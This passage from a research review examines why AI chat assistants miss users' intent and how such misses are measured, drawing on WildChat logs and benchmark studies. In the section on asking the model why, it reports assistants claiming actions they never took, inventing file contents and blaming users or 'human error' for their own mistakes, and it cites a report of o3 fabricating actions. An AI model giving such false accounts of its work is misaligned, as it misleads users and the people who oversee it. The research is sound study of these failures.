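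That is 60 percent of the conversations they checked but only about 4 percent of the full set, and the automatic screening may have missed others. Most often, in 221 conversations, users assumed the assistant could read a web page. In another 85 they used it as a calculator, in 84 they asked it to run code, and in 62 they asked for something other than text, such as a picture. Four rarer types, including assuming it remembered an earlier chat, appeared in five to eight conversations each.

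O'Brien and colleagues inferred these beliefs from the prompts, because nobody asked the users about them. Someone who writes "can you run the above code and test if it works" may believe that the assistant can run code, or may be unsure and asking anyway. The WildChat assistant could not browse the web or run code. Many current assistants can do both, so some of the same requests would now be reasonable.

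Users who misunderstand what the assistant can do can also misunderstand why it missed. In one conversation, a user shared a link to an article and got a summary of something else. The user replied, "What are you talking about?" and gave the article's title. The model had never received the article, but a user in that position might conclude that it had misunderstood the article and ask it to read more carefully.

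Some of these beliefs seem to outlast a failure. O'Brien and colleagues used IP addresses as a rough stand-in for users. Of the 144 addresses with a conversation that assumed web access, 26 had more than one such conversation. Of the 62 with a request for a picture or other non-text output, none had such a request in a second conversation. This may be because users can easily see that a picture is missing, but a plausible summary of a page the assistant never read gives them little reason to change their minds. It's also possible that people who wanted pictures stopped using the assistant.

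### Is the prompt to blame?

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied a chatbot that made conversation with Amazon Alexa users. They found that unclear user messages were a major source of errors, including replies that ignored what the user had said. But the chatbot also often made reasoning errors when the context was unambiguous. It was much weaker than current assistants, so these results show only that both kinds of failure can occur.

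Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces to separate the wording of a request from the way the user delivers it. In one original request, the user asks how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals at most one further detail per message.

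They ran 15 models on six tasks, such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. The models scored an average of 39 percent lower when the details arrived one at a time than when they received the complete request. Scores fell even though, on tasks with a single correct answer, the model could try again after each new detail and the conversation ended as soon as it succeeded.

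The rewording was not the main reason, because the models kept about 95 percent of their original scores when the researchers put the same pieces in a list and sent them in one message. For two OpenAI models, Laban and Hayashi also tested ways of repeating the details. The table gives the models' average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the details arrive | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
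| The original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| The pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. In both, the model's final input includes a single message with every detail, but in the last row an unsuccessful conversation comes before it. GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower with that conversation included, and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower. This supports the idea that one miss can make another more likely, which the repair rates in chat logs could not establish. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the model's own failed answers and how much from the scattered messages around them.

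Laban and Hayashi suggest that models answer too early, make assumptions about missing details and then rely on those early answers. If so, a user who blames an unclear prompt is partly right, because the first message left out details the model needed. But by the end of the conversation the user had supplied all of them, and the model still failed more often than if it had received them all at once.

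The results also varied widely between attempts. The researchers ran each request ten times and measured unreliability as the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores:

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

When the details arrived one at a time, the gap averaged about 50 points, more than double the gap for complete requests, but the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16 percent. The same request could therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single failure is weak evidence that the prompt was bad. A user who rewords a request and gets a better reply may credit the new wording when the old wording would have worked on a second try.

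The simulated user is a limitation, because real users don't usually give only one detail per message, and many would object when the model made a wrong assumption. But splitting the request into two messages was enough to cause the problem with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Did the model misunderstand the intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation for the drop. They argue that models can still do the task but fail to work out what the user wants. They divide the probability of a reply R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

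P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The sum covers every intent I that the user might have. P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to that intent given the conversation C, and P(R | I) is the probability that it would write the reply R given that intent. A model could be excellent at replying to a given intent and still fail because it assigns most of the probability to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that when a conversation is ambiguous, a model falls back on what an average user would want.

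They tested a remedy on four of the same tasks. A second model, the "mediator", rewrote the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answered. The researchers gave the mediator general rules that another model had drawn up by comparing failed conversations with complete requests for the same tasks.

| Model | Complete request | Details one at a time | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
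| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The 92.7 for GPT-5.2 may be slightly too high, because its scores on the four tasks average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model. This supports the claim that the models could do much of the work once they had a clear request. It doesn't establish that misunderstood intent caused the original failures, because the mediator both made the request explicit and removed the assistant's earlier answers from the input. One of its rules was to use only details provided by the user and ignore the AI's responses. If models fail because they rely on their own earlier answers, as Laban and Hayashi suggest, the mediator should help for that reason too.

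A better test would give the assistant the rewritten request while keeping the earlier conversation in place. The final-message condition in Laban and Hayashi's experiment comes close to this, and it recovered roughly half of the loss for both models. Their plain list of details, sent in one message, worked better than the mediator for GPT-4o-mini (84.4 versus 73.9), although the two experiments differed in other ways. The mediator may have lost or distorted some details in rewriting them.

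Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That can be true in ordinary use. If a baker never mentions that the butter has to stay solid, a model can only guess. But in this benchmark the user eventually supplies every detail. The mediator succeeds using only the conversation and its general rules, which shows that much of the missing intent could be recovered from them.

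As further evidence, they state that models of all sizes suffer about the same "degradation", roughly 60 percent. They seem to have mistaken the share of their scores that models kept for the share they lost. In Laban and Hayashi's results, models kept an average of 61 percent of their scores, and individual models lost between 34 and 50 percent.

### Did it forget?

Many users have received a reply that ignores a detail they gave early in the chat. Within a single chat of moderate length, that detail is usually still in the model's input, even though "it forgot" is a natural explanation.

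Liu and colleagues tested whether the model misses the user's intent because it has lost details from the conversation. They added Mem0, a program that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, but GPT-4o-mini's score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. A summary of the conversation raised it to 54.7. If lost details were the cause, restoring them should have helped more.

A detail may have little effect on the reply even when it is still in the input. Laban and Hayashi found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. To users, this looks just like forgetting. Repeating the earlier details in every message, the usual remedy for forgetting, also helps a little. It raised GPT-4o's score by about 6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 11.

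The length of a conversation can also matter. One student wrote that hallucination happens "when tokens get very large", which Shoufan and Esmaeil classify as a misconception. Individual tokens don't grow, but the student may have meant that the number of tokens does. That explanation may be right, since Shoufan and Esmaeil themselves cite research in which performance fell from 72 to 31 percent on long reasoning tasks.

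Across separate chats, however, the WildChat assistant had nothing to forget, because it received no record of earlier sessions. It didn't always make this clear. When one user said their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, the assistant asked whether they would like to continue.

### Did it copy the nearest text?

The student described models as checking a dataset for the closest piece of data, which is close to the idea of an answer by association. The puzzle and riddle experiments suggest that text common in the training data does influence replies.

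The word "check" is wrong in this description. A language model writes by adding likely pieces of text, so it can reproduce a famous passage but can also produce a sentence that no document contains. By itself, it does not search a collection of documents and select the best match. Some assistants do search the web or a set of files, in a separate step that adds text to the model's input.

In one programming conversation, a user asked for code to analyse a well-known dataset about the passengers of the *Titanic*, and the model used the correct column names without seeing the file. In another, a user gave a link to a less familiar weather dataset, and the model wrote code for columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour", but the file had a single column for the date and time instead. The model seems to have produced names that a weather file would plausibly have, whereas a search for the nearest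 text might have returned the wrong file's columns or nothing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the *Titanic* names were correct because that dataset is common in training data.

These cases also give some support to the explanation that the model lacks data, as do requests for current information. In one conversation, a user asked the model to update a script for the new version of a Python library, ran into errors, and diagnosed the problem as "pyrogram version outdated". The diagnosis was probably right, since the model's training data stopped at a fixed date. The user then provided a link to the official documentation, which the model could not open.

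More training data would not prevent every error. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research showing that models can make factual errors even about well-covered subjects. Lack of training data is an even weaker explanation for the counter-top advice about butter, because the user had typed the deadline into the message. If the user had left it out, no training set could have supplied it.

Whether a bug caused the miss is harder to judge from the chat alone. The experiments on puzzles and the car wash suggest that a model can miss the user's intent while all the software works as designed. But the software around a model can also fail. Some students complained that models ignored attached files, and a user may be unable to tell whether the model used a file poorly or never received it.

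### Asking the model why

Some users ask the model to explain its own mistake. In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined 24 WildChat conversations in which users pursued an error over several turns, and analysed excerpts from six of them in detail. Most of the errors in those excerpts are factual. The cases show what can happen when a user asks for an explanation, but not how often it happens.

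In one conversation, GPT-4 gave the wrong number for the asteroid Perdix and agreed when the user corrected it. The user then asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" The model replied that this was "not a hallucination" but an error in the information provided. When the user asked where it had found that information, it said that the error had not come from any specific external source, although its earlier explanation had implied one.

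The thesis takes its title from a user who wanted a link to a laptop's driver page. After several bad links, the user complained, and the model replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had no web access and had never checked.

Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The user treats the model as someone who can answer for a mistake, and the model produces text that reads like such an answer. According to Erdal, the explanation cannot be meaningful because the model has no memory of why it wrote the earlier reply. Erdal bases this claim on how language models work, and the transcripts do not test it. The claim may also be slightly too strong. The model processes the earlier conversation again when it writes an explanation, so an accurate explanation is possible in principle, although the model can also write a plausible one that is inaccurate.

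Users can also influence the model's explanation by suggesting a cause. In another of Erdal's conversations, the user asked whether some broken links were "fake websites you made", and the model replied that they were. The user's long opening prompt had told the model to make up answers it did not have, so this admission may have been partly true. But in the asteroid conversation, the model rejected the user's suggestion that it had hallucinated. Neither an admission nor a denial from the model is good evidence of what caused the miss.

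Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about reasons. The WildChat assistant's settings are public, so O'Brien and colleagues could tell that it had not opened a web page or run a program. It therefore could not have reviewed a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, as it told one user, or tested some code on a website, as it told another.

When the invented weather columns caused an error, the model told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and that the columns existed, without mentioning that it had guessed the column names. A user who accepted this advice would have searched for a fault in their own data. In another conversation, a user asked why the model's total differed from the result of the counting program it had supplied. The model attributed the difference to "human error" in manual calculations, although no human had done any.

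Some users' explanations were correct. One user asked the model to call a random function to choose a chess rook's moves, then questioned whether it had done so. The model eventually described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples", which is consistent with the assistant's settings, under which it could not have run the function. But repeated questioning can also produce a false answer. Another user repeatedly asked to see a log file that the model could not access. The model first explained this correctly but later gave made-up contents for the file.

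The problem also occurs in models newer than those in WildChat. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report on OpenAI's o3, which "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and elaborately justifies them when the user confronts it. These findings concern claims about actions and do not measure how often a model correctly explains why it misread a request.

Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study of tools for judging the credibility of information, in which explanations made users trust the AI more whether or not its judgements were accurate. Users who ask a model why its reply missed their intent might therefore believe a false explanation and trust the model more.

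The model's explanation can still be worth testing. If the explanation is that the model overlooked the baker's deadline because it came after the question, the baker can try both orders in several new chats. If the replies miss the deadline more often when it comes last, the explanation has some support, although it could still be a correct guess made without any access to the cause.

Often the user doesn't need an explanation. In another conversation in the thesis, a student corrected several false statements about a Canadian court case. The model apologised, replied "You are correct," and made more mistakes. The student then pasted in 175 words of accurate background. When one error came back in a later paragraph, the student told the model to rewrite the paragraph without mentioning the family's involvement, and did not ask why the error had come back. The model did so without apology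 or explanation, and the student thanked it.

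## Can a miss be measured from the conversation alone?

The student with the court case could judge each rewritten paragraph against what they wanted, but someone who reads the transcript later has to infer what the student wanted from the text. Most evaluations rely on such an outside reader, or on a model in the same role. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalised language systems from one 2025 conference. All 31 tested their systems offline, on stored or simulated data, and only two also ran a study with real users.

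### How well outsiders guess

Balepur and colleagues tested whether a model judge could stand in for users. In 90-minute interviews, 21 researchers used an assistant that inferred their interests from papers they had picked, proposed ways to tailor a report, and wrote it. The participants found 73 percent of the results satisfactory. Some of the faults they found concerned intent, such as proposed changes that strayed from the question. Model judges predicted the participants' ratings no better than always guessing the most common rating, so they could not stand in for these users. The sample was small, and everyone used the same tool.

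People outside the conversation also have trouble recognizing misses. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found some agreement between users and outside annotators, but their ratings differed by two points or more in 33 conversations. Annotators sometimes overlooked things that had bothered the user, such as an impolite or out-of-date reply, and the two groups disagreed about which replies were too long or too short.

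Outsiders also disagree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. The two annotators for each pair agreed only 47.4 percent of the time (kappa = 0.19). Annotators and model judges agreed somewhat more often, at 59.0 percent, but the model judges are outsiders too.

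Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence, because both may judge quality differently from people. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, two model judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human annotators' scores.

*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.95 between model-judged scores and the satisfaction of 420 users, but each data point is the average for a whole type of request, such as asking for advice. This only seems to contradict the findings above, because a model judge can correctly find that assistants do worse at creative requests than at factual ones without being able to tell whether a particular story disappointed the user who asked for it.

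### What the next message gives away

The user's next message might reveal what an outsider cannot guess. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested this on the English conversations from Kim and colleagues' dissatisfaction study, whose participants had marked the ChatGPT replies that disappointed them. A user message counted as "dissatisfied" if it came straight after a marked reply, regardless of its content. Of the 824 messages, drawn from 107 conversations, 147 (17.8 percent) counted as dissatisfied.

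Each method ranked the messages from most to least likely to be dissatisfied. Suppose a method ranks ten messages, two of them dissatisfied, and these come first and fourth. A person reading down the list finds the first one immediately, so the share of dissatisfied messages read so far, called *precision*, is 1/1. On reaching the second, the person has read four messages to find two, so precision is 2/4. *Recall*, the share of all dissatisfied messages found so far, has risen from one half to one. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the whole list, and a common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each dissatisfied message:

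(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

A perfect ranking scores 100 percent. A random ranking scores about 17.8 percent, the share of dissatisfied messages in the data, because precision stays near that share however far down the list a person reads. This figure is exact only for a very long list, because a lucky hit near the top of a short list raises the score a lot. Each test set had about 247 messages, and random orderings of that many would average roughly 19.5 percent.

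The table gives the scores for four of the twelve methods, with the standard deviation across five random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Method | Preceding reply only (%) | User's message only (%) | Reply and message (%) | Message and the user's previous one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0 ± 6.9 | 33.1 ± 2.7 | 33.0 ± 6.3 | 33.2 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-5.1, without examples | 20.3 ± 2.4 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 19.9 ± 0.7 | 23.7 ± 2.0 |
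| Outlier detection, BERT | 24.3 ± 2.0 | 21.2 ± 4.2 | 25.5 ± 4.2 | 22.0 ± 3.4 |
| Outlier detection, OpenAI | 26.2 ± 1.2 | 20.0 ± 2.1 | 27.5 ± 2.5 | 32.8 ± 4.6 |

The researchers trained BERT-small, a compact language model, on the labelled messages. Outlier detection uses a model from the BERT family or OpenAI to convert each message into a list of numbers, then looks for messages unlike their neighbours.

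The best scores, about 33 percent, are clearly above chance but too low to flag dissatisfaction reliably. In such a ranking, only about a third of the messages at or above a typical dissatisfied message are dissatisfied. Saito and colleagues conclude that users' messages contain cues to dissatisfaction, and GPT-5.1's results support this, since it did better with the user's message than with the reply. But BERT-small, the strongest classifier, scored almost as well from the reply alone as from the user's message, so the user's reaction added little or nothing.

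BERT-small's results may also be inflated because the researchers divided the data by message, so messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. If a user disliked most of the replies in a long conversation about essay writing, a classifier could learn that essay vocabulary predicts dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues point out that each item contains at most one earlier turn, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

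GPT-5.1, by contrast, was at a disadvantage. It had not been trained on the data, and it answered only yes or no, so messages with the same answer could not be ranked against each other. It was also instructed to answer yes if the user "might be feeling dissatisfied", which makes false alarms more likely. The gap between 26 and 33 percent therefore does not show that a small trained model understands users better.

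### "SHORTER"

One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, got one, and replied "SHORTER". Readers can infer very little about the user's mood from that word alone. Read with the original request, it shows that the user has gone from describing a whole task to demanding one change. Saito and colleagues found that such messages were easier to detect when the method also received the user's previous message. The dissatisfied messages that benefited averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that scored highly with or without the previous message, and they differed more in style from the previous message.

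The improvement depended heavily on the method. The outlier score rose from 20.0 to 32.8 percent with OpenAI's numbers but barely changed with BERT's, and the trained classifiers did not improve. The study compared 48 combinations of method and input on a small dataset, so the highest scores are probably partly due to luck. The five divisions also reuse the same 824 messages, so the spread in the table understates how much results could vary with new users.

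Users don't always change their style when a reply displeases them. A user who wanted unusual uses for a brick wrote "10 more" and then "5 more". The user had marked the reply in between as dissatisfying, but the two messages are nearly identical, and outlier detection missed the second. A human reader could reasonably miss it too, because someone delighted with the first ten uses could write the same thing.

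A conversation can also suggest dissatisfaction that the user did not report. A user working on a website's search function received instructions for one part of the code and then pasted in the name of another part. GPT-5.1 treated this change as a sign of dissatisfaction, although the user had not marked the reply. In Japanese conversations that the researchers collected themselves, a user looking for a television drama wrote, in translation, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." Most readers would call that a repair, yet the user had not reported any dissatisfaction. The exchange would therefore count as a failure in a study of repairs but not in a study of self-reports.

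Including the previous message did not help in Japanese, Polish or Spanish, where combining the message with the preceding reply generally worked better. This could reflect how people complain in different languages, but the samples are tiny, with six dissatisfied messages in the Spanish one.

The experiment's largest gap is the 50 of 157 English conversations that the researchers had to drop because the user wrote nothing after the disappointing reply. These users had told Kim and colleagues that they were dissatisfied, but no method based on the next message could detect it. The labels also cover every kind of dissatisfaction, including with false statements and refusals, so even a detector that matched them perfectly would not single out missed intents.

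### When the error is known in advance

Researchers can avoid guessing by damaging a good reply themselves. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then planted an error in four different ways, which gave 2,000 faulty replies:

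- swapping cause and effect
- deleting an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts
- replacing a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one
- reversing a piece of logic, such as "true" to "false"

Gemini also wrote three pieces of feedback for each error, in the style of a slightly lazy user: a correction ("You forgot to import json."), a pointer to the problem ("Check your if statement."), and a bare objection ("Nope."). A model then revised the faulty reply with or without feedback, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the error was gone. The table shows the share of errors fixed.

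| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Objects only | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Points to the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Gives the correction | 95.6 | 80.8 |

(The paper's text gives 42.7 and 77.9 percent for Qwen without feedback and with the correction, but the results for the four types of error average to the figures above.)

More specific feedback helped more, and it helped the smaller model most. The value of a bare objection is less certain, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried the two weaker levels of feedback on only 400 errors per model. In the appendix, Gemini fixed fewer swapped causes and effects after "Nope" (79.6 percent) than after no feedback (84.8 percent).

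The title claims more than these results support. Gemini fixed 86 percent of the errors with no feedback, and it could hardly have done so without detecting most of them. The next stage supports the claim better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed Gemini 3 Flash's error, the judge preferred that revision 54.6 percent of the time. Yet it preferred the original reply to the damaged one in at least 96 percent of comparisons. Apparently it could spot an error when nothing else had changed, but often overlooked the error when the revisions also differed in style. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, so the judge may have preferred them for their style.

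Planted errors are easier to measure than natural misses. Each one has a definite correction, and the model that wrote the feedback had exact information about what was wrong, whereas a real user may be unable to say why an essay sounds cold. Planting errors works less well in creative writing, because changing a detail in a poem rarely makes it wrong. When the researchers tried to plant errors there, only 59 percent of the replies they checked by hand were invalid, compared with 92 percent for the difficult requests.

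Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The share of revisions that addressed the problem rose from 70 percent without the feedback to 89 percent with it for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. Here, though, the checking model judged both revisions by whether they did what the feedback asked, and only one had received the feedback. The check was also unreliable on this material, agreeing with human annotators at a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

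The researchers also removed about half of the feedback because it would not apply to every user with the same question. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This was reasonable for a study of general improvement, but it excludes the cases most relevant to measuring intent, because the user has just revealed a requirement that no outside reader could have known.

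### Failures without telltale words

Someone auditing a large log first has to find the failures in it. Searching for "wrong" or "I meant" will turn up complaints, but many failures leave no such words behind. Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*, measured how well search systems find these failures in 507,729 English WildChat conversations from 2025. (These come from the later release of WildChat, with its spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic.)

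A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, read every conversation and flagged 14,743, or 2.9 percent, as containing an error. A larger model grouped these by type of failure and wrote 40 search queries, each matching about 22 conversations on average. One query is for conversations in which the assistant contradicts itself about whether it can make pictures. In one match, the assistant offers to create images, the user asks for a gorilla with a pencil for a torso, and the assistant replies that it cannot generate images. Nobody in the excerpt mentions a contradiction, and a search for "can't generate images" would also return many conversations where the assistant was consistent.

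The table gives the scores of four systems. The first score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the first ten results are matching conversations and when those matches appear near the top.

| System | Score for the first ten results | Matches found in the first 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| Search by similarity of meaning (Gemini) | 0.097 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.2 searching in four rounds | 0.113 | 13.7 |
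| GPT-5.2 ranking a pool that includes every known match | 0.431 | 83.7 |

The last system could not work in practice because the researchers added the known matches to its pool by hand. Its results show that recognising a failure is much easier than finding one. Tchuindjo and colleagues describe the recognition as reliable, but a score of 0.431 seems too low to justify that. OpenAI models produced most of the labels, so GPT-5.2 may agree with them partly because it makes the same mistakes as those models.

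An auditor can avoid the search problem by having a model read every conversation, as the researchers did to build the test, but the results then depend on what the model is asked to look for. Potts and Sudhof's annotator labelled 63 percent of its WildChat conversations as failures, while GPT-5.4-nano, the annotator used to build the test, flagged 2.9 percent. The conversations come from different years, but the definitions also differ. GPT-5.4-nano looked for an identifiable lapse in the assistant's behaviour, such as a dropped instruction or a broken format, while Potts and Sudhof also counted replies that left the user's need unmet. Neither percentage can therefore be treated as the general rate at which assistants miss the user's intent.

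### Comparing the methods

The four main ways of measuring misses count different things.

| Method | What it counts | What it overlooks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Replies that the user says fell short | Misses that the user never noticed | Users can misjudge how much a reply helped |
| Follow-up messages | Reactions that the user typed | Users who leave or put up with the reply | An ordinary request can look like a complaint |
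| Model annotators | Replies that look wrong to a model | Needs that the user never typed | Models can agree with each other and be wrong |
| Constructed tests | Replies that break a requirement set by the researcher | Needs that nobody thought to test | The test may be harder or easier than ordinary use |

Users' own reports are the closest measure of what they intended, but they are less reliable on whether a reply served that intent. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solving crosswords rated one OpenAI model as significantly more helpful than the others. Its help significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. Confident, fluent wrong answers may have seemed helpful. A baker could likewise praise the advice to melt the butter and discover the problem only when the cake came out flat.

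Other data in a log are even harder to interpret than messages. *BoRP* (2026) points out that a long session can mean the user was absorbed or confused. Some studies use several signs together. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), for example, combined a model's score for each reply with positive or negative words in the user's next message. This catches some complaints that a model would overlook, but neither sign shows when a programmer gave up on a plausible reply without saying so and wrote the code by hand.

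Constructed tests have the clearest answer keys, although the quality of those keys varies. Some of the queries behind the Constraint Score require counting the words in a line of a poem, which a program can do. The key for RIFTS, however, depended on a forecast of what users would do next.

A company that only needs to know how often its assistant misses does not have to identify every miss. It could have a model annotate all its conversations and ask a random sample of users whether the reply met their need. Let *f* be the share of all conversations that the model flags, *s* the share it flags among those that users call misses, and *a* the share it flags among the rest. The estimated rate of misses is then

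m = (f − a) / (s − a)

If the model flags 60 percent of the misses, 20 percent of the other conversations, and 30 percent of all conversations, the estimated share of misses is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20), or 25 percent. The model would misjudge many individual conversations, but the estimate could still be about right.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the sample. If *a* is really 25 percent instead of 20, the rate falls to about 14 percent, so the company would need answers from many users. It would also need to survey people who left after a single reply, because a survey that appeared only when the user wrote again would miss failures like those in the 50 conversations that Saito and colleagues had to drop.
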